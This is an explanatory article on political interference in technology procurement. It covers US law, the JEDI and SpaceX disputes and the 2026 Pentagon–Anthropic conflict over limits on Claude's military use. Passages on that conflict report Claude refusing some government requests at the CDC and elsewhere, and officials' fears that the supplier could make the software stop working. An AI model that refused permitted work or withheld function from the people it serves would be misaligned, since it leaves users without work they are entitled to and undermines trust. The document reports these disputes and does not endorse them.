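# Political interference by heads of government in the regulation and procurement of technology companies

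## How governments regulate and buy technology

A head of government, meaning the person who leads the executive branch (the US president, for example, or a prime minister), has two kinds of power over technology companies. Officials under that leader write and enforce rules that companies must obey. They also spend public money on what the companies sell. In 2026 the power to buy became the subject of two federal lawsuits in the United States, after Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two limits on what the Department of Defense could do with Claude. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, and the court papers use that name.)

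### Rules for everyone, contracts with one supplier

Governments regulate by making rules that bind everyone they cover. A rule requiring AI developers to test their models before release, for example, would also apply to developers that do not want to work for the government. Procurement is a government's purchase of goods and services under rules on competition, fairness and spending. Unlike a regulation, the resulting contract binds only the parties who sign it, so a company can decline terms it dislikes.

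The difference shrinks when the buyer is very large. The US federal government committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) put the total slightly higher, at $808 billion, and attributed $521 billion, or 64.5%, to the Defense Department. The department is also the largest federal buyer of technology, and its demands on bidders can become de facto rules well outside the military, as Axios noted in *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

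Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act shows how government purchasing rules can affect the wider market. Congress required federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, but placed no such duty on the commercial market. The procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) writes in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their products than to maintain separate lines for the government and everybody else, and that other large customers began to ask for the same accessibility documentation.

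An agency can have a similar effect without a statute, either by making a condition mandatory for bidders or by giving higher scores to those who meet it. In Tillipman's view, higher scores often have more effect at first, because suppliers adjust before anyone has announced a requirement. Contractors also pass conditions on to their suppliers. A main contractor that certifies compliance to the government risks liability under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes the certificate false, so it has reason to write the government's conditions into its subcontracts. An AI developer that has never signed a federal contract may therefore still have to meet them.

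Despite its size, the government does not win every negotiation. Most federal purchases of AI go through the commercial products part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. Goodwin and Salem, in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA*, point out that this part treats the government as one more customer, which can ask for wider rights than other buyers get but cannot require the supplier to grant them. AI developers also have plenty of other customers. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, describes AI as a technology that private companies have mostly paid for and built for civilian markets. The firms Bowne surveyed and interviewed considered the Defense Department an attractive customer despite its contracting procedures. Established contractors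 may have less freedom. Tillipman observes that they lobby, protest and sue over terms but rarely walk away.

### Who decides in the United States

Congress passes the statutes that give agencies their powers and money. Agencies then write regulations within those limits, usually after publishing a proposal and inviting comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside agency action that exceeds a statute or skips a required procedure. It can also set aside action that is "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts their own evidence.

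Government purchases are made by contracting officers, who have authority to commit the government to a contract. In a typical competition, they publish a solicitation, score the offers against its criteria and check that the winner is a responsible supplier. A losing bidder can protest to the agency, to GAO or to the US Court of Federal Claims. To bar a company from federal contracts generally, the government ordinarily uses debarment, which gives the company notice and a chance to respond.

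The Defense Department buys some of its advanced technology through "other transaction" agreements, to which the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million, was one of them. The parties to such agreements negotiate their own protections and ways of settling disputes, as Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She calls the growing reliance on deals with individual vendors "regulation by contract" and considers it a poor way to govern surveillance or autonomous weapons, because it lacks the public deliberation and permanence of a statute.

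A president does not normally pick the winner of a competition for a federal contract. But the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, or Procurement Act, lets a president set purchasing policies that he considers necessary for "economy" or "efficiency". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, presidents have cited the Act when attaching conditions to federal contracts. President Biden used it in late 2021 to require that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. The order lasted less than two years. *A Missed Opportunity*, a law review note, counts four inconsistent appeals court opinions on it, and the reach of the Act remains unsettled.

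### Orders, memoranda, directives and posts

Leaders and their subordinates give instructions in several forms, and these differ in who must obey them and in how much checking comes first.

An executive order is a written, signed instruction from the president, mostly to federal officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes the usual procedure. An official drafts the text, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, circulates it to interested agencies, often for three rounds of comment. Justice Department lawyers review its legality before the president signs it, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, then generally publishes it. President Kennedy set this procedure in a 1962 executive order, but a president who ignores it faces no penalty. An order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers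 or on a power that Congress has delegated.

A presidential memorandum can have the same legal effect as an executive order. The Justice Department advised in 2000 that a directive's effect depends on its substance, not its title. In practice, the two differ mostly in publicity, because the Federal Register prints a memorandum only when the president determines that it has general applicability and legal effect. Many national security memoranda stay classified for years or decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019).

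Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tell agencies how to carry out policy. Goodwin and Salem stress that a memorandum does not bind companies until an agency turns it into contract terms. In a recent example, President Trump signed an executive order entitled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and OMB followed with a memorandum on "Unbiased AI Principles". The Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to put an AI clause in their contracts and warned that a breach could mean termination. OMB guidance can also become a requirement over time. FedRAMP, the security approval scheme for cloud services, began as guidance and soon became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into statute.

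A department directive is an instruction from the head of a department to its staff. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a system for any purpose the law allows, regardless of the supplier's own policy. Suppliers encountered the order as a demand in negotiations.

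A social media post needs no drafting process or legal review, and officials have not always known how to respond to one. When Trump tweeted his disapproval of the Navy's move to expel Eddie Gallagher from its SEAL force, a Navy spokesman said the service follows the president's lawful orders and was waiting for further guidance, according to Government Executive's *Sometimes, Executive Orders Are No More Powerful Than Tweets* (2019). More recently, a single unnamed source told ION Analytics that Justice Department staff read Trump's posts as executive orders, though this account describes how staff behave, not what the law requires of them.

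Courts look at a post's content and consequences to decide whether it can be challenged. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a challenger generally needs a "final agency action", a step that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) applied this test to a post in which Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised such a ban but argued that the court should not read the post literally. Judge Rita Lin disagreed and found that the ban was final action because the head of the department had announced a definite position, effective immediately. Another sentence of the post directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lin thought it a close call whether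 that was also final action and did not decide.

Courts cannot directly review the president's own acts under that statute, so challengers usually sue the agencies that carry them out. Social media posts can also be evidence of motive in these suits. CBS News, in *From Truth Social to judicial decisions*, found at least a dozen cases in which judges who ruled against the administration cited posts by Trump or senior officials.

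### Usage policies and technical limits

A large language model is a computer system that developers train on massive amounts of text to find patterns in language and produce humanlike responses. With access to other software, it can also carry out tasks, sometimes with little or no supervision. Its output can be wrong or differ from what its developers intended.

Developers try to control such systems through contracts and technical means. The contract includes a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the AI company's system. Customers can break these terms, and the supplier's remedy usually comes afterwards. A developer can also train a model to decline certain requests, and the model then refuses them even where the contract permits the use. Monitoring software checks requests or answers while the model runs. Depending on its setup, it may only keep a record, or it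 may alert someone or block the activity.

A supplier can combine these controls or leave some out. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not see how the Defense Department used Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, and had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy. A monitoring tool assigned risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed and called the policy "a purely contractual limit". OpenAI described a different arrangement for the Pentagon agreement it announced in February 2026. The disclosed terms mostly refer to existing law and department policy, while OpenAI says it keeps the model on a cloud service it controls, with automated filters and security-cleared staff. Tillipman asks which side prevails if those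 filters block something that an "any lawful use" clause allows, which the published terms do not specify.

Judges have disagreed about how separate Anthropic's contract terms are from its model training. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers on a fix, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. The appeals court in Washington took refusals of government users' requests more seriously. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". On that view, the department had reason to fear that a defence system built on Claude might not respond when needed, whatever the contract said.

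### The courts and their vocabulary

Most federal lawsuits begin in a district court, before a single judge. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, where three judges normally decide the case, and some challenges to agency decisions start there. Anthropic sued in both kinds of court because the Defense Department had acted against it under two statutes. Judge Lin's district court in California heard one case, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other. Appeals from California go to a different court, the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit's decision does not overturn Judge Lin's.

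A preliminary injunction is a temporary court order that prevents harm while a case continues. The plaintiff must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted one on 26 March 2026. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* restrained the agencies "pending final resolution of this action" but left the Defense Department free to switch to another AI supplier by lawful means.

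A judge can grant summary judgment, a decision without a trial, when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. The judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the request. In the California case both sides asked for summary judgment, and on 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the claims. For claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge works mainly from the administrative record, the file an agency compiles to document its decision.

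The D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. A party that loses before a panel can ask the same judges to reconsider or ask the full court to rehear the case (rehearing en banc), which full courts seldom agree to do. Anthropic requested both on 13 October (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

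### Ordinary government or a breach of the rules?

Voters elect leaders partly to decide how the state spends its money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the administration's recent proposals for AI contracts, still calls using procurement for policy goals "time-honored and often appropriate" in *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026). According to The Regulatory Review, courts generally accept that a president may influence an agency's decision, provided the agency can justify that decision under the governing statutes. A military also has an interest in not depending on a product whose maker restricts its use.

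Tillipman points out that the government is the only customer that also writes rules for its suppliers and controls access to the market. An official who cannot get a contract term through negotiation may have other powers available, which Congress granted for other purposes. This raises the question of whether a leader who presses one company over its safety policy is governing normally or breaking the rules that bind the government.

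## Lawful political direction and improper interference

Political leaders give political direction when they use their legal powers to set policy for agencies. Interference is the use of public power over a named company without legal authority, for reasons the law does not allow, or without following the required procedure. A president who tells every department to buy cheaper software is giving direction, even if the policy is foolish and some suppliers lose business. It is interference if the president has officials mark down one company's bid because its owner annoyed him, even if the company would have lost anyway.

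Improper interference, as used here, requires a use of public power that singles out a company. A president who only insults a company in a speech has not used public power over it, though the insult may later help to explain why an official acted. An illegal order covering a whole industry is not interference in this sense because it does not single out a company. Lawful decisions can also be very harsh. For example, a government that stops buying from a supplier for a permitted reason may put it out of business.

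### Arguments for control and for insulation

The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) contain strong versions of the arguments for and against close presidential control of agencies. The case concerned whether the president could dismiss without cause a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, based his argument on accountability. He reasoned that voters elect the president but not regulators, and that if the president can dismiss regulators, voters know whom to blame when the regulators do badly. He also argued that insulating an agency does not keep politics out of it, because an agency the president cannot control often becomes more obedient to Congress.

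Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, used the history of the FTC to question whether insulated agencies were ever run by neutral experts. William Humphrey became a commissioner in 1925 after a career in Congress. He had close connections to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation, and Gorsuch thought he got the job more through party loyalty than expertise. The rule against dismissal without cause protected him regardless of his expertise.

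Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that some decisions should depend on judgment, expertise and the public good, not only on who is in office, and still less on who is "disfavored or owed a favor". Congress gave commissioners long fixed terms so they could build up knowledge. It also reserved seats for the minority party and restricted dismissals, which made it harder for a president to use an agency against enemies or to reward allies. Sotomayor added that companies had organised their affairs on the understanding that some government decisions would not depend on favouritism, or at least not on that alone.

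Roberts's argument works best for general policy. If a president wants stricter rules on mergers, voters can see the change and judge it, and companies that dislike it can campaign together. Elections are a much weaker check on the treatment of a single company, since few voters would ever learn that officials had scored its bid unfairly, and some might approve. Gorsuch also saw this danger, writing that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but that a president who controls many agencies can also pursue it with a new rule from another and a prosecution involving a third. Shielding officials from presidential control is only a partial answer, because they can have favourites of their own.

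### What a US president may now order

Departments such as Defense have long been under the president's direct control. Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission differently in 1914, allowing the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, after President Franklin Roosevelt fired Commissioner William Humphrey. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied the decision broadly to other agencies run by boards.

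In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3 and overruled Humphrey's Executor. The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive powers when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Because the Constitution gives those powers to the president, the majority concluded, the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the decision effectively ends the requirement that the FTC include members of both parties.

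The majority did not decide whether Congress may still protect from dismissal members of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, or judges on the Court of Federal Claims, which hears protests over government contracts. In a separate case the same day, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her post while her lawsuit continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case.

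Trump had already tightened control over independent regulators by other means. Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), requires them to send significant regulations to the White House for review before publication, as executive departments had done for decades. The order also lets the president's budget director adjust the agencies' spending, within the law, and requires their chairs to consult the White House regularly about priorities. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) defends the order on the ground Roberts later used, that all executive officials are subject to the president's supervision.

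The order and the ruling give the president more control over officials without giving those officials new powers over companies. An FTC commissioner who follows the president's wishes still has to act under the same statutes. Roberts wrote that the president is "not all powerful", and the order applies only as far as existing law permits. But officials who expect to be fired for refusing an instruction are less likely to refuse. The order also bars federal employees from taking a legal position on behalf of the United States that contradicts the president or the attorney general, unless one of them authorises it. An agency lawyer who thinks an instruction is illegal can warn colleagues but cannot make that view the agency's official position, so companies have to rely more on the courts.

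### Five questions

Five questions help separate direction from interference. Each comes from law or scholarship, although no US statute or court combines them into one test.

An official needs legal authority to act, however good the reason. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Administrative Procedure Act applies the same principle to agencies.

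Political direction aimed at one firm calls for more care over reasons and procedure than a general rule does, though singling out a company is not improper in itself, since every contract award does so. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller put generality first among the requirements of a legal system in The Morality of Law (1964). US courts also treat general rules differently from individual decisions. In Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise property valuations across Denver without hearing each owner, and it contrasted this with an earlier case in which officials had assessed particular owners for the cost of a street. The D.C. Circuit drew a similar line for presidents in Sierra Club v. Costle (1981). It accepted private White House meetings about a general pollution rule but warned that conversations about the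 outcome of an individual's case could raise due process problems.

Whether political direction is lawful depends partly on whether the statute allows the reason for it. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. In D.C. Federation of Civic Associations v. Volpe (1971), a congressman had threatened to withhold money for Washington's subway until officials approved a bridge. Judge David Bazelon wrote that this pressure was enough to invalidate the approval, because the subway money had nothing to do with the merits of the bridge. Political reasons are not always improper, however. Four justices in State Farm added that a new administration may reasonably weigh the costs and benefits of a policy differently from the last one.

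The main sources for determining whether officials followed the required procedure are the Administrative Procedure Act and Accardi v. Shaughnessy (1954). Joseph Accardi, who was facing deportation, alleged that the attorney general had circulated a list of people he wanted deported, although an immigration board had not yet decided their cases. Justice Department regulations required the board to use its own judgment. The Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not dictate the result while those regulations stood, even though he was the board's superior and could have changed them. A similar problem would arise if a president told contracting staff which bidder to choose when the rules required them to judge the bids on merit.

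Unlike some other countries, the United States has no general legal rule that the consequences of government action must be proportionate. The closest equivalent in procurement is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's debarment rules. These allow officials to exclude a contractor to protect the government but not to punish the contractor, and the length of the exclusion should match the seriousness of the cause.

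A decision about a named company is interference if it clearly fails on any one of authority, reason or procedure. A decision that targets one company or has an excessive effect may still be lawful, but an effect far larger than the stated problem requires is some evidence that the official reason is a pretext.

### The JEDI cloud contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, was a Defense Department plan to buy cloud computing from one company for up to ten years and $10 billion. By April 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft remained in the competition. Trump had often criticised Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owned The Washington Post. On 18 July 2019 he said that he was getting "tremendous complaints" about the contract from other companies and would take a close look at it. Mark Esper, who became defense secretary five days later, then reviewed the programme.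 The department chose Microsoft on 25 October.

Amazon sued in the Court of Federal Claims in November, alleging among other things that the department had given in to pressure from Trump. Fortune (2020) reported that Amazon asked to depose Trump, Esper, former defense secretary James Mattis and five other people. The department's inspector general was already investigating. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) covers the competition and the claims about the White House, but does not assess whether Microsoft deserved to win.

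The department had authority to buy the service and to give the whole contract to one company. The inspector general found the choice of a single company reasonable and consistent with procurement law. A president may also ask the defense secretary to look into a purchase of this size. An instruction to exclude Amazon regardless of its bid would have been improper, because it would have overridden the competition.

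Trump's criticism singled out Amazon and its owner, but others had also questioned the contract. Oracle, which had failed to meet the initial requirements, had complained to the department, to auditors and in court that the competition favoured Amazon. Esper said that members of Congress from both parties had also raised concerns with him. These complaints gave Esper a permissible reason to review the contract, whatever Trump's reason may have been.

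The evidence on procedure is mixed. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the selection process had followed the applicable rules. But the court had already stopped work on the contract in February 2020, because Amazon was likely to show that officials had wrongly evaluated one part of Microsoft's proposal. The department asked the court to return the case so that it could correct the problem, then chose Microsoft again on 2 September. The inspector general did find that staff broke the rules after the first award by mistakenly sending Amazon confidential information about Microsoft's bid. Procedural failures happen without political pressure, and this one could have helped Amazon, the company Trump disliked.

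Amazon lost one very large contract, JEDI. The department did not bar it from other work, and Amazon was already supplying cloud services to the armed forces. Losing a competition is a normal risk for a bidder, so the size of the loss is little evidence of punishment. Whether JEDI was a case of interference therefore depends mostly on the reason for the decision.

### Why the JEDI investigation could not settle motive

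The most direct allegation came from Guy Snodgrass, Mattis's former chief speechwriter. He wrote in a book that Trump called Mattis in the summer of 2018 and told him to "screw Amazon" by keeping it out of the competition. According to Snodgrass, Mattis told his staff he would not do so and that the department would run the process legally and ethically. Mattis told investigators he could not confirm the story and did not recall discussing JEDI with Trump. He also said the book was full of inaccuracies and that he had felt no pressure from anyone. Snodgrass stood by his account.

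Other people who attended Mattis's staff meetings might have resolved the conflict. Investigators asked four of them whether Mattis had said that Trump told him to "screw Amazon", but a department lawyer instructed all four not to answer. The lawyer cited the presidential communications privilege, which lets a president keep certain conversations with officials confidential. The same lawyer sat in on seven interviews, including Esper's. Esper could say that the review was his own decision, but not whether Trump had told him to conduct it.

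The inspector general objected that his office was itself part of the executive branch and would keep the information confidential. The White House eventually offered written answers, subject to its own further review, but would not commit to how many questions the witnesses could answer. The investigators declined because they could not ask follow-up questions, and concluded that they could not determine the full extent of contacts between the White House and senior defence officials. Presidents have ordinary reasons to protect conversations with advisers, so a claim of privilege does not show that anyone had something improper to hide. But it weakens the argument that presidential control makes government more accountable, at least in this case, because voters could not learn what the president had told his subordinates.

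The government's best evidence came from the people who scored the bids. None of them told the DoD Office of Inspector General that they had felt outside pressure, and the White House did not know who most of them were. That makes a direct instruction to the evaluators unlikely. Their accounts are weaker evidence against Amazon's broader claim that Trump's public attacks had influenced the team "consciously or unconsciously", because people cannot reliably report a bias they have not noticed. The investigators also finished their work months before the second award, so their interviews could not cover the re-evaluation.

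The lawsuit did not fill these gaps. The government and Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the bias claim, arguing that Amazon had known of Trump's remarks before the award and should have complained then. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. United States*, Campbell-Smith (2021) rejected that argument because a bidder cannot challenge how officials carry out an evaluation before they do it. At that stage the judge had to treat Amazon's allegations as true, and she made no findings about them. The Defense Department still denied that the White House had influenced its decisions, MeriTalk reported, while a Microsoft spokesman said the procedural ruling changed little.

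On 6 July 2021, under a new president, the department cancelled the contract. Nix and Capaccio (2021) quote its explanation that JEDI no longer met its needs after years of delay and changes in technology. It planned instead to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon under a new programme, which CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* identifies as the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability. The cancellation left no award to contest, and no court ever ruled on whether bias had affected the original decision. The evidence supports fairly well the view that the evaluators behind the first award tried to judge the bids fairly, but it offers much less support for the claim that the White House stayed out of the matter.

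### The threat to SpaceX's contracts

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk over a budget bill, Trump posted that the easiest way to save billions of dollars was to end the government contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies. SpaceX, which launches military satellites and carries astronauts for NASA, held the largest contracts.

A standard term in most government contracts allows the government to end them early "for convenience" and pay the supplier for work already done. Courts rarely object unless officials acted in bad faith, and saving money is a permitted reason. But Trump's post singled out Musk's companies, came during an argument with him and identified no contract that was overpriced or unnecessary. Cancelling the contracts because Musk had criticised the bill would have been interference, and possibly unconstitutional punishment for speech.

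No agency had examined the contracts for this purpose before Trump posted. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that administration officials had since reviewed the contracts and concluded that they could not end most of them, because the Defense Department and NASA depended on the work. Cancelling them all would also have been out of proportion to a search for savings, since in June 2025 SpaceX's Dragon was the only American spacecraft certified to carry NASA crews to the International Space Station.

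Trump's likely motive was easier to see here than in the JEDI case, but the mass cancellation he had suggested did not happen, so his post was more a threat to interfere than a completed act of interference. The reported review does not show that legal limits protected SpaceX, because its reason for keeping the contracts was practical. A supplier that the government could easily replace would not have had the same protection.

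## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude

The Defense Department already relied on Claude, much as it relied on SpaceX, when it began to dispute Anthropic's terms. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Claude was one of the few AI models available for classified work. The military used it through Amazon's top-secret cloud and software from Palantir, a defence contractor. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who led the negotiations with Anthropic, acknowledged that the company was "deeply embedded" in the department, according to Fortune (2026).

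### Two years under the old terms

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Defense Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025. The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, authorised Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified cloud work. The two-year agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July.

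Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. Officials knew about these limits and had accepted them, so it is hard to argue that the limits themselves were alarming.

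Michael took charge of the department's AI work in August 2025 and began reviewing its contracts with Anthropic, some of which dated from the Biden administration. He thought the terms were too restrictive and wanted them to be "rational relative to our mission set", as Fine Day Radio quotes him. A new official may reasonably want to change a supplier's terms, as any customer might.

The argument began in the autumn over GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving commercial AI models to its three million military and civilian staff. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses", a demand Anthropic dates to September. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged emails and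 draft contract language.

### The January memorandum

Hegseth's order of 9 January 2026 on "any lawful use" clauses was part of one paragraph in a six-page AI strategy from the Department of War (2026). He wanted the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Models had to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wanted AI agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Staff had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend.

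By the five questions in the previous section, this was political direction. Hegseth set terms for his own department's purchases, applied them to every AI supplier, and did not mention Anthropic. Companies that disliked the clause could decline to sell. He may well have had Anthropic in mind, since news reports at the time linked the company's negotiations to his remark that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". But a general rule is not improper just because one company's conduct prompted it.

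### What Anthropic would and would not allow

By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article sympathetic to the administration, also lists weapons development as a permitted use.

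Amodei publicly explained the two remaining limits on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). One limit covered fully autonomous weapons, which he described as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. The other limit covered mass surveillance of Americans, but he supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. The boundaries of both limits are unclear. Officials could fairly ask how many Americans' records an analyst may search before the surveillance becomes "mass", or whether a commander who approves a list of targets at the start of a battle is still in the loop.

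Both limits were purely contractual and separate from Anthropic's training of Claude. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic had blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom.

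### The disputed incidents

The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeals court's record also describes refusals of government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic says it built Claude Gov for such work. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that the standard version may refuse classified material and that the company trained Claude Gov to handle it better.

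These refusals show that training can block legitimate government work, but they are weaker evidence about the version of Claude the military was using. Anthropic gave evidence that, apart from the talks over usage limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and the Defense Department did not dispute this.

Michael also alleged that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in military operations. He later told the court that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Albergotti describes what was probably the same conversation, in which Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered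 that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every contract draft Anthropic had proposed allowed missile defence.

AIChief reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied in a court declaration that anyone at the company had asked for a role in approving operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael's public account also fits an offer of written exceptions better than a demand for a telephone call. He recalled that Anthropic offered one exception for the missiles and another for a drone swarm, and that he objected because he could not predict every case he would need. That is a reasonable complaint about the contract, but it differs from the claim that Anthropic wanted to approve operations as they happened.

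The remaining incident concerned the US raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Someone from Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic denied expressing concern and suggested there had been a misunderstanding, but news reports that Anthropic filed in court said it had raised concerns with Palantir.

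Judge Lin could not tell from the department's file whether the question was about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and the government does not dispute that Amodei told the department before 27 February that he did not object to it. The D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute over whether the contract barred this use of Claude, yet Michael had written that the contract clearly permitted it. The incident still gave commanders some reason to worry that a supplier who asks about one secret operation will object to the next, but there is no account of Claude failing during the raid.

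### The ultimatum and the two posts

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the government or anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, he threatened to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. His January memorandum had given officials until July to put the new clause into contracts.

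Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Civilian agencies began to comply that day.

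In a post a little over an hour after Trump's, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do business with it. He said the company's real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He nevertheless said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months.

Michael then set out the reasons for a designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the written determinations a day later. On 4 March Anthropic received two notices, one citing Section 3252, a defence procurement law, and the other citing Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

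Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Amodei also described the recent talks as productive in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), and repeated that private companies had no role in operational decisions.

### The government's case for setting the limits

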